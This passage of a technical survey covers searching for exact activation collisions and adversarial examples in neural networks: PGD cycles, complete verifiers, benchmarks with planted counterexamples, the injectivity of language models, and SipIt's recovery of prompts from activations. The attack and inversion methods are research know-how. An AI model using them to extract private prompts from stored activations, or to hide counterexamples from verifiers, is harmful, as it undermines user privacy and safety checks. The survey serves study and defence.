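Gradient search tries to minimise (ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5)². At x = 0 the ReLU is inactive, and a small change in x leaves the feature at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, so PGD stays at x = 0 for any step size and number of steps.

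The solver's constraints are that z = x − 1 lies between −3 and 1 and that y equals 0.5. Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, which contradicts y = 0.5. Setting a = 1 gives z = 0.5, so the solver returns x = 1.5. With a budget of 1.4, z could not exceed 0.4, so y could not reach 0.5 and the solver would prove that no match exists.

The solver has only found the guide itself, which lies within the budget. Adding a second input coordinate that the feature ignores produces a real collision between two different inputs. Let the source be (0, 0) and the guide (1.5, 5). The guide is now outside the budget, but (1.5, 0) is within it and has the same feature as the guide. Gradient search from the source still fails.

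Random starts help gradient search. In the version with one input, a uniform random start in [−2, 2] lands above 1 with probability 1/4, and from there the gradient points towards 1.5. Ten starts all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6 per cent, and 17 starts reduce this to under 1 per cent.

Restarts are much less useful if many features have this problem at once. With ten separate copies of the example, a random start must land above 1 in all ten inputs, which happens about once in a million tries. Gradient search usually works better on real layers, because each pixel affects many neurons and some of them are active.

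Even from a good start, PGD may not reach an exact match, because its steps have a fixed size under an ℓ∞ budget. For example, if the target is 1.5 and PGD starts at 2 with a step of 0.2, it moves to 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4, then alternates between 1.6 and 1.4 forever. It needs smaller steps to reach the target.

### PGD that repeats itself

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that cycles are also common in ordinary attacks on labels. These cycles occurred on the boundary of the ball, typically where the loss keeps rising outside the ball and each projection brings the search back. Each step of PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the current point, so once the search returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same steps indefinitely.

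One method stores a short hash of each perturbation and stops when one recurs. It gives the same robust accuracy as a full run, because the steps it skips could not have succeeded. On twelve defended classifiers with a limit of 1,000 steps per image, it saved between 2 and 96 per cent of the steps.

They also compared PGD with cycle detection against Auto-PGD, the part of AutoAttack that adapts its step size and uses momentum, partly to avoid cycles. Both attacks had up to 500 steps per image. PGD with cycle detection was stronger on five of seven CIFAR classifiers. It left robust accuracy 7 to 11 points lower than Auto-PGD did on four of these (59.05 against 70.09 per cent in one case), but only 0.2 points lower on the fifth. Auto-PGD was stronger on the other two, by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

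The large gaps are surprising because both searches follow the gradient of the same loss. Doldo and colleagues did not tune Auto-PGD for these models, so its settings may explain part of its disadvantage. The comparison is still a good reason not to assume that a more elaborate attack is stronger. Plain PGD is not enough by itself either, since its robust accuracies differed by up to 7 points from those RobustBench reports for the same CIFAR-100 models using a combination of attacks.

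A cycle proves that one run has failed, but not that the ball contains no solution. In the example with one input, PGD started at 0 repeats immediately. Cycle detection would rightly stop that run, even though there is a match at 1.5.

### How many vulnerable images PGD missed

For some classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues could determine whether an adversarial example existed within the budget for every image in the test set. The table covers five MNIST networks. Four are convolutional, one trained for each budget using Wong and Kolter's relaxation. The fifth is fully connected and was trained on PGD examples.

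| Vulnerable images, per cent | No attack | Found by PGD | Exact | Best earlier upper bound | Share PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ε = 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 5.82 | 11 |
| Convolutional, ε = 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 17.50 | 18 |
| Convolutional, ε = 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 35.03 | 21 |
| Convolutional, ε = 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 62.49 | 43 |
| Fully connected, ε = 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 15.41 | 12 |

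(The last column leaves out images that the network mislabels without an attack.)

The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded. It also found them for images that PGD missed, which numbered 27 of the 10,000 test images in the first row and 976 in the fourth. In the fourth row, PGD therefore missed 43 per cent of the correctly classified images for which the solver found an adversarial example. LAFEAT, which attacks through hidden layers, also found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, but only a complete search can count all such misses.

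These figures are for a fairly weak version of gradient search. Tjeng and colleagues used a single random start per image when they examined which images PGD missed. More restarts or a stronger attack would probably close some of the gap. Each row is also a different network, so the larger ball does not explain all of the rise from 11 to 43 per cent. At the same distance to the nearest adversarial example, PGD did worse on the networks trained for larger budgets.

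PGD was most likely to fail when an image's nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the ball, where few starting points lead to success. Tjeng and colleagues warned that someone could make a network look robust under PGD by training it so that its adversarial examples all lie near the edge.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, later did something similar to test verifiers. They trained 26 small networks, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, to misclassify chosen points while resisting PGD everywhere else. Each planted perturbation changes every input number by at least 98 per cent of the budget, so it lies near a corner of the ball. Of 260 planted examples, they kept the 206 for which AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each found nothing.

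In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the misclassified regions were tiny. The planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, with budgets of 0.5 and 0.2. The result shows that a very long gradient search can fail even with ten inputs. It doesn't show how common such examples are in ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues selected the examples for being hard to find. Complete verifiers also missed most of the planted examples when given 100 seconds for each.

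All of these experiments test for wrong labels. Neither Tjeng and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues compared a solver with gradient search on hidden-layer collisions, so the gaps are only indirect evidence of how often gradient search misses a collision. I expect it to miss exact collisions more often than wrong labels, because the inputs that get a wrong label usually fill a region with some volume, while the inputs that match a guide exactly may form a much thinner set or a single point.

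### The cost of a complete search

A network's size does not reliably predict how long the solver needs. Tjeng and colleagues tested two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The solver took 3.5 seconds on the classifier with an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image and 136 seconds on the one with an average of 546.

The solver took an average of only 15 seconds per image on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, although about 1,900 of them were unstable. It could rule out about seven of the nine wrong labels in advance. For a digit classifier with just 500 ReLUs, it could rule out none, and it reached its 20-minute limit on 16 per cent of images. Setting most of that network's smallest weights to zero reduced the share of timeouts to 3 per cent and hardly changed the network's ordinary accuracy. A collision search has no labels to rule out, but it can skip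 every layer after the one it tries to match.

Gradient search can make the solver faster. In *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues first run PGD to find an adversarial example. The nearest adversarial example cannot be further from the input than this one, so the solver can search a smaller ball, where more ReLUs are stable. They report speedups of up to 69 times over other complete tools. This method would not work directly for exact collisions, because if PGD finds only an approximate match, the nearest exact match could be further from the source.

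An annual competition tests what current verifiers can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) both list benchmark networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, and some of its tasks allow changes to only one pixel. Its inclusion does not mean that any tool solved its harder tasks. The CIFAR-100 classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000.

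In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks, 1,182 with counterexamples and 1,982 with proofs. A deliberately simple entry that relied on PGD for its counterexamples found 1,007, but it took part in fewer benchmarks, so the difference is not due entirely to PGD.

The competition tasks are not a random sample, and harder sets exist. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers trained with the aim of making such proofs possible. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each check and left 5 per cent unresolved overall and 14 per cent on the worst network.

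A verifier can also finish its search and return a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found that three well-known verifiers reported some networks as proven robust even though those networks contained planted counterexamples. Two of the verifiers were built on the same faulty assumption about how pooling layers work, which the developers then fixed.

Rounding is also a problem for exact collisions, because solvers and networks both use arithmetic of limited precision and an equation allows no error. Under the 2026 competition rules, a counterexample that meets the output conditions only to within 0.0001 earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. A computed collision that must match thousands of activations would often fall into this category.

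### Deciding whether a layer has any collisions

So far the guide has been fixed. We can also ask whether any two inputs in a ball collide. To check this, we put two copies of the network in the same program and require their activations at layer k to be equal and their inputs to differ by some minimum amount. The query format that the competition introduced in 2026 can express properties involving several copies of a network.

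In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) determined how hard it is to decide whether a single ReLU layer with no limit on its inputs is injective. They start from an earlier theorem. Each region of the input space has its own set of active neurons, and the layer is injective exactly when the weight vectors of the active neurons span all d input dimensions in every region. If the vectors don't span all d dimensions in some region, an input there can move slightly without changing the output of any active neuron.

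The theorem lets us ignore the biases, so the neurons active at an input x are inactive at −x, apart from borderline cases. At least d neurons must be active at each of these two points, so an injective layer with d inputs needs at least 2d neurons. VGG-16's first layer has 27 inputs and 64 outputs per patch, so it meets this requirement, but that is not enough to prove that it is injective.

Froese and colleagues prove that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete, even if each neuron has at most two nonzero weights. Therefore, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Checking whether the active neurons in a given region span the space is easy, but there may be exponentially many regions to check.

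The earlier theorem led to an algorithm that examines up to about 2ᵐ or mᵈ regions, whichever is smaller, for m neurons and d inputs. Froese and colleagues reduce mᵈ to (d + 1)ᵈ. With 5 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this lowers the limit from 10¹⁵ to 7,776. It does not help with a VGG-16 patch, which has 27 inputs and 64 neurons, because 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) is already smaller than 28²⁷ (about 10³⁹). Froese and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in m + d in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP.

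The hard part is covering all possible guides, since one fixed guide takes only a linear program.

A deep network is injective if all its layers are, but it can also be injective when some of them are not. For example, a ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero, but it causes no collisions if the previous layer only outputs numbers that are positive or zero.

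## Collisions when inputs are discrete: language models and random one-layer networks

Froese and colleagues ask whether a ReLU layer has collisions when its inputs can be any real numbers. A language model accepts only strings of tokens, and there are finitely many of these up to any fixed length. This makes exact collisions so unlikely that there are probably none to find. Other networks with discrete inputs must have collisions, often in huge numbers, but researchers have still not found them with the searches they have tried.

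### Why two prompts almost never collide

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, different prompts almost surely have different states at the last position of the final layer. Only the last position depends on the whole prompt, because the state at each position depends on the token there and the tokens before it. The result also rules out exact collisions at earlier layers, because two prompts with identical activations at every position of some layer would end in the same final state.

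The proof takes two fixed prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's parameters θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

1. Every component of the model is real-analytic in the parameters, so h is too. (Mishra and colleagues use the same property in their proof about steered activations.)
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a line in a plane.
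3. The function h is not zero everywhere, because at least one choice of parameters separates the two prompts. If their last tokens differ, let every layer pass the embeddings through unchanged and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ only at an earlier position, set one attention head so that the last position reads the token there.
4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets of measure zero still have measure zero when combined. Random starting parameters therefore avoid all of them with probability one.

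Suppose a model represents each of two tokens by a single number, a and b. The tokens collide only if a = b, and the pairs (a, b) that satisfy this form a line in the plane. A pair drawn from a Gaussian distribution has zero probability of landing on that line.

Training could still push the parameters onto that line. For example, the loss (a − b)²/4 decreases as the tokens become more alike. A gradient step of size η multiplies the difference a − b by 1 − η, so a single step of size 1 merges any pair of tokens, but distinct tokens stay distinct if the step size is between 0 and 1.

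Nikolaou and colleagues prove that training a transformer with cross-entropy and step sizes between 0 and 1 almost surely avoids such a merger. The determinant of the matrix of derivatives of a training step is real-analytic, and it is positive when all parameters are zero. By the argument in step 2, it can vanish only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot reduce its volume to zero. After any finite number of steps, the parameters therefore still have zero probability of lying in the collision set, whichever training examples each step uses.

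The theorem requires a smooth activation function such as GELU or tanh, so it does not cover ReLU. Anyone can also build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The proof also assumes exact real numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that it does not cover clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice. Computers store each parameter with a limited number of bits, so the models they can store form a finite set, which itself has measure zero. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect no collisions in real models, but it cannot rule them out.

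### Billions of pairs without a collision

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and computer code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none at any layer in six models from the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families, or in these four:

| Smallest distance between two prompts | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
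|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances are probably smallest in the first layer because many prompts end in the same token, and one layer of attention has added little information about the earlier tokens. Much of the growth in distance with depth is only a change of scale. Von Strauss found that states in Llama and Qwen models get longer with depth, and that the distances between close neighbours stay roughly constant relative to that length.

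A random sample is a weak test for collisions because few of its prompts resemble each other. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took the ten prompts with the smallest distances, added each token in the vocabulary to each of them in turn, and compared the results. They again found no collisions in either GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. They report 343 billion comparisons per model, which fits Gemma's vocabulary, but GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give only about 13 billion.

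### Recovering the prompt from its activations

If no two prompts share a state, the state identifies the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the exact text from one layer's activations at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token fixed and searches for the second token in the same way, and so on.

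For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million tries, while guessing whole prompts could take about 10⁹⁴. SipIt also uses gradients to choose which token to try next.

The researchers tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, ten of them random strings. It recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also always worked but took more than an hour. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based prompt search, took 1.7 hours and recovered none of the text. Exact recovery is a harsh test for HardPrompts, which was designed to find prompts that work about as well as the original. Even so, gradients helped recover the text here only when an exact check followed each guess.

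SipIt also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It tried an average of about 60 tokens per position on Mistral and 270 on Llama. Errors in the activations don't prevent recovery if they are smaller than half the smallest distance between the states that different next tokens would produce.

The theorem implies that the final last-token state is enough to identify the prompt, but SipIt needs the states at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from a single state to future work. They argue that anyone who stores or transmits a full set of activations should protect it as carefully as the text.

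### Near-collisions and rounding

The theorem gives no lower bound on the distance between two states. In the example with two tokens, a step size of 0.5 halves the difference at every step. After 20 steps the difference is less than a millionth of its original size, but the tokens still do not collide. Approximate collisions therefore remain possible at any given tolerance.

Rounding activations can make two different states identical if they are close enough. Von Strauss defines the margin M of a set of prompts as the smallest distance between any two of their states. No two states can collide if rounding moves each by less than M/2, but the closest pair can meet halfway if rounding can move both by M/2. Rounding each of d numbers to the nearest multiple of a step Δ moves a state by at most Δ√d/2, so a step smaller than M/√d cannot cause a collision. For Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096, this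 bound is M/64.

He ran Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on up to 100,000 texts, saved the last-token states, and then rounded them. There were no exact collisions among the original 16-bit states or among the states rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs out of up to 5 billion, mostly in the later layers.

This 4-bit rounding was very coarse. It used evenly spaced levels over a range set by the largest number in any state at that layer. If the largest number is 100 and most are near 1, the levels are about 13 apart, and every number smaller than 6.7 becomes zero. At 8 bits they would be about 0.8 apart. Von Strauss notes that giving each coordinate its own scale can reduce the distortion, so a better 4-bit format might cause fewer collisions or none.

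He also reports that collisions appeared exactly where the step-size condition failed. However, he estimated each layer's margin as the nearest-neighbour distance that 99 per cent of prompts exceed, while the condition depends on the closest pair of prompts.

Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead, to 4 or 8 bits, and found no collisions. The two results are compatible, because a model with rounded weights can still compute finely graded activations. They report that rounding the weights more than doubled the smallest distance between states, but by their figures, 4-bit rounding increased it by a factor of only 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5 for Mistral-7B.

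Even with ordinary 16-bit activations, some long prompts must share the same last-token state. In Llama-3.1-8B, this state has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Each token from the vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and the model accepts much longer prompts. This count does not identify the colliding prompts. It also does not guarantee a collision across all positions, because each extra token adds about 17 bits to the prompt but 65,536 bits to the activations.

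### Freely chosen embeddings do collide

An attacker who can replace tokens with arbitrary vectors, as in Fort's experiments, chooses from a continuous range of inputs instead of a finite list. If the attacker controls T vectors of d numbers each, the model maps T·d numbers to a last-token state of d numbers. As with image classifiers, a continuous map to fewer dimensions must have exact collisions, so controlling two vectors is enough to guarantee that collisions exist, whatever the model's parameters.

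With ten free vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker has 40,960 adjustable numbers and must satisfy 4,096 equations to match a given last-token state. This typically leaves 36,864 dimensions of colliding inputs. Matching the states at all ten positions requires satisfying 40,960 equations, as many as there are adjustable numbers, so counting dimensions no longer shows whether collisions exist.

The finite list of inputs is therefore essential to the theorem, and the transformer matters much less. A single layer with random real-valued weights behaves the same way, because two different whole-number inputs can collide only if the weights satisfy an exact equation with whole-number coefficients, which has probability zero.

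### A layer that must have collisions

Now suppose such a layer rounds each output to one bit. The input x is a list of n numbers, each −1 or 1. A random matrix A maps x to m numbers, and an activation function φ maps each of these to −1 or 1. The entries of A are Gaussian with variance 1/n, so the inputs to φ have a standard deviation of 1.

The ratio α = m/n is the number of output units per input unit. If α is below 1, there are 2ⁿ input patterns and only 2ᵐ possible output patterns, so collisions must exist. With 1,000 input units and 500 output units, an average of 2⁵⁰⁰ input patterns map to each possible output pattern.

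Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, ask whether an efficient algorithm can find one. Cryptographers call a function collision-resistant if none can, and they use such functions to produce short fingerprints of data. (In the paper, x holds a network's weights and A holds the data, but the mathematics is the same.)

The searcher may choose both inputs freely, which makes a collision easier to find than when one input is given. Sabour and colleagues' task of making one image imitate another is similar to the harder version, where one input is given.

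Most of the analysis uses a square-wave activation, which outputs 1 when its input is between 0 and some width w, −1 between w and 2w, and so on. When w is small, a slight change in the input can flip the output, so the outputs for two clearly different inputs agree about half the time.

The overlap of two inputs, q = x·y/n, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they differ in half their entries. There are about 2 to the power n(1 + H) pairs with overlap q, where H is the binary entropy of the share of entries that differ. Each pair agrees on all m outputs with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the expected number of collisions is about

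2 to the power n(1 + H − α).

For q = 0, H is 1, so collisions exist up to α = 2. Benedetti and colleagues also derived thresholds for larger w, and these thresholds closely matched the results of exhaustive searches with up to 24 inputs.

### The overlap gap property

A layer can have many collisions and still have them arranged so that many search algorithms fail to find one. Benedetti and colleagues compare two collisions, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), by averaging the overlap between x₁ and x₂ and the overlap between y₁ and y₂. A layer has the overlap gap property if, for some number r and some middle band of overlaps, no set of r collisions has every pairwise overlap inside the band. For r = 2, this means that any two collisions are either close together or far apart.

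In the limit of very small w, their calculation gives this property whenever

α > (1 + H)/log₂(1 + r).

For q = 0 and r = 5, the threshold is 2/log₂6, or about 0.77. Between α = 0.77 and α = 2, exponentially many collisions exist, but they have a gap. The formula assumes that the r collisions are arranged symmetrically. The researchers confirmed this assumption only for r = 2.

In *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026), the same eight researchers show how a gap blocks a search. They consider online algorithms, which see the columns of A one at a time and must fix each entry of x and y before seeing the next column.

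Suppose such an algorithm runs on r matrices that share their first t columns and are otherwise independent. It makes the same choices for the first t entries on each matrix, because the columns it has read so far are the same. The remaining entries can be made independent, so any two of the results overlap by about t/n. The value of t is chosen so that t/n falls inside the forbidden band. If the algorithm succeeded on all r matrices, it would produce r collisions that cannot exist. This requires a gap that holds across the r matrices, which the researchers also prove. An algorithm that succeeds on one matrix with probability p succeeds on all r with probability at least pʳ, so p must be extremely small.

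They complete this proof for an activation that changes sign at K random points between −κ and κ, with K odd. If κ and K are large enough, an online algorithm's chance of finding two widely separated colliding inputs shrinks exponentially as n grows.

For the square wave, Benedetti and colleagues rely on a related result about stable algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when A changes slightly. In similar problems, these include some message-passing methods and Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent.

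A gap is good evidence that searches that improve an answer step by step will fail, but much weaker evidence that no other efficient algorithm will work. The known exception is Gaussian elimination, which quickly solves systems of linear equations even when their solutions are widely separated. It is an exact algebraic method, the same kind that finds null-space collisions when inputs are continuous. The 2026 proof leaves open whether algebraic, lattice-based or quantum algorithms could succeed.

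The gap also concerns inputs that differ in a fixed share of their entries, so pairs that differ in very few entries can still collide. Benedetti and colleagues propose removing these collisions by first passing the data through an error-correcting code, which keeps any two inputs to the layer far apart.

### How actual searches fared

Benedetti and colleagues examined two ways of searching for a collision. One starts at a random input and flips a few entries in the hope of leaving every output unchanged. They calculate that the expected number of collisions within t flips is about

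C(n, t) · e^(−cα√(tn)),

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t entries and c is a constant that depends on w. With n = 10,000, cα = 1 and a single flip, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰. A local search from a random start therefore fails because there is almost certainly no collision nearby.

The other method, reinforced approximate message passing, can reach inputs much further from the starting point. It repeatedly updates an estimate of each entry and gradually pushes the estimates toward definite values. With w = 0.6, it found collisions only up to α ≈ 0.15. The number of iterations grew as a power of n, and the exponent rose steeply as α approached 0.15.

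The search failed between α = 0.15 and the start of the calculated gap, which is at α ≈ 0.9 for this width. This is consistent with the theory, which only sets an upper limit on where stable algorithms can work, but the gap found with r = 5 cannot explain the failure. A larger r might reveal a gap at lower α, or a better algorithm might succeed there.

Both searches also fix one input at random before looking for the other, so they give up the freedom to choose both inputs, which makes collisions easier to find than second inputs. The activation also matters a great deal. For a sign function, which outputs 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, the 2026 paper cites message-passing methods that find a second input up to α ≈ 1.1, though without a full proof.

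### An algorithm that finds collisions

The 2026 paper also proves that collisions are easy to find when there are few outputs per input and the activation is constant above some threshold κ ≥ 0. The sign function is an example, with κ = 0.

For every small enough β > 0, there are positive constants α₀ and c such that, if α < α₀ and κ ≤ c/√α, an efficient online algorithm finds two inputs x and y with |x·y| ≤ (1 − β)n for which every entry of Ax and Ay is at least κ. For large n, it succeeds with at least a fixed positive probability.

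Every input to φ is then in the range where φ is constant, so x and y have the same output. The algorithm works in three stages.

1. Give x and y opposite signs in the first βn/2 entries. This makes them different enough.
2. Give them the same sign in each later entry. For each of the m outputs, keep track of the smaller of the two partial sums, sᵢ. When the next column a arrives, choose the sign of Σ aᵢe^(−λsᵢ), with λ = √(2/π), or about 0.8. This is a weighted vote in which outputs with low sums count most.
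3. Use the last columns to raise the sums that are still too low. Let only the lowest sums vote, and repeatedly halve the number that take part.

For example, suppose two outputs have sums of −1 and 2, and the next column would add 0.3 to the first and −0.5 to the second. An unweighted vote would give 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and choose the minus sign. The weights are about 2.2 and 0.2, so the weighted vote is 0.57 and the algorithm chooses the plus sign. This raises the lower sum to −0.7 and reduces the higher one to 1.5.

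If the sums start at zero, the voting rule leaves on average at most about 7 per cent of them negative after 10m columns, and 0.5 per cent after 20m. Voting alone would need about m log m columns to leave none negative. The third stage avoids the extra factor of log m, so the algorithm works at a fixed α however large the network is.

The proof covers only very small values of α. Its guarantee for the third stage applies once the average of e^(−λsᵢ) falls below e^(−499λ), which takes about 1,500 columns per output at the proven rate. In simulations with β = 0.1, a version of the algorithm almost always succeeded at α = 0.16 and κ = 0.03, which is about six inputs per output. At α = 0.22 and κ = 0.06 it succeeded less often as n grew, and at α = 0.30 and κ = 0.09 it almost never succeeded in large networks.

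The researchers attribute this change to the product κ√α, but α must also matter on its own. When κ = 0, the product is zero for every α, yet the expected number of inputs that make every output positive is 2^(n − m), which vanishes when there are more outputs than inputs.

The theorem also implies an exact collision for a random ReLU layer without biases. Reversing every sign in x and y makes all the numbers that enter the activation zero or negative, so the layer outputs only zeros for both inputs. This does not help an attacker who must imitate a particular image or stay within a budget around it, because the algorithm chooses both inputs itself and makes every output zero.

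The hardest open case in the 2026 paper is an activation that outputs 1 when its input is between −κ and κ, and −1 otherwise. For small κ, the algorithm finds collisions by pushing all of the activation's inputs above κ. For very large κ, almost every output is 1, so collisions are trivial to find. In between, for example at κ ≈ 0.675 and α ≈ 0.9, where each output is 1 about half the time, no known algorithm finds collisions, and no one has proved that finding them is hard.
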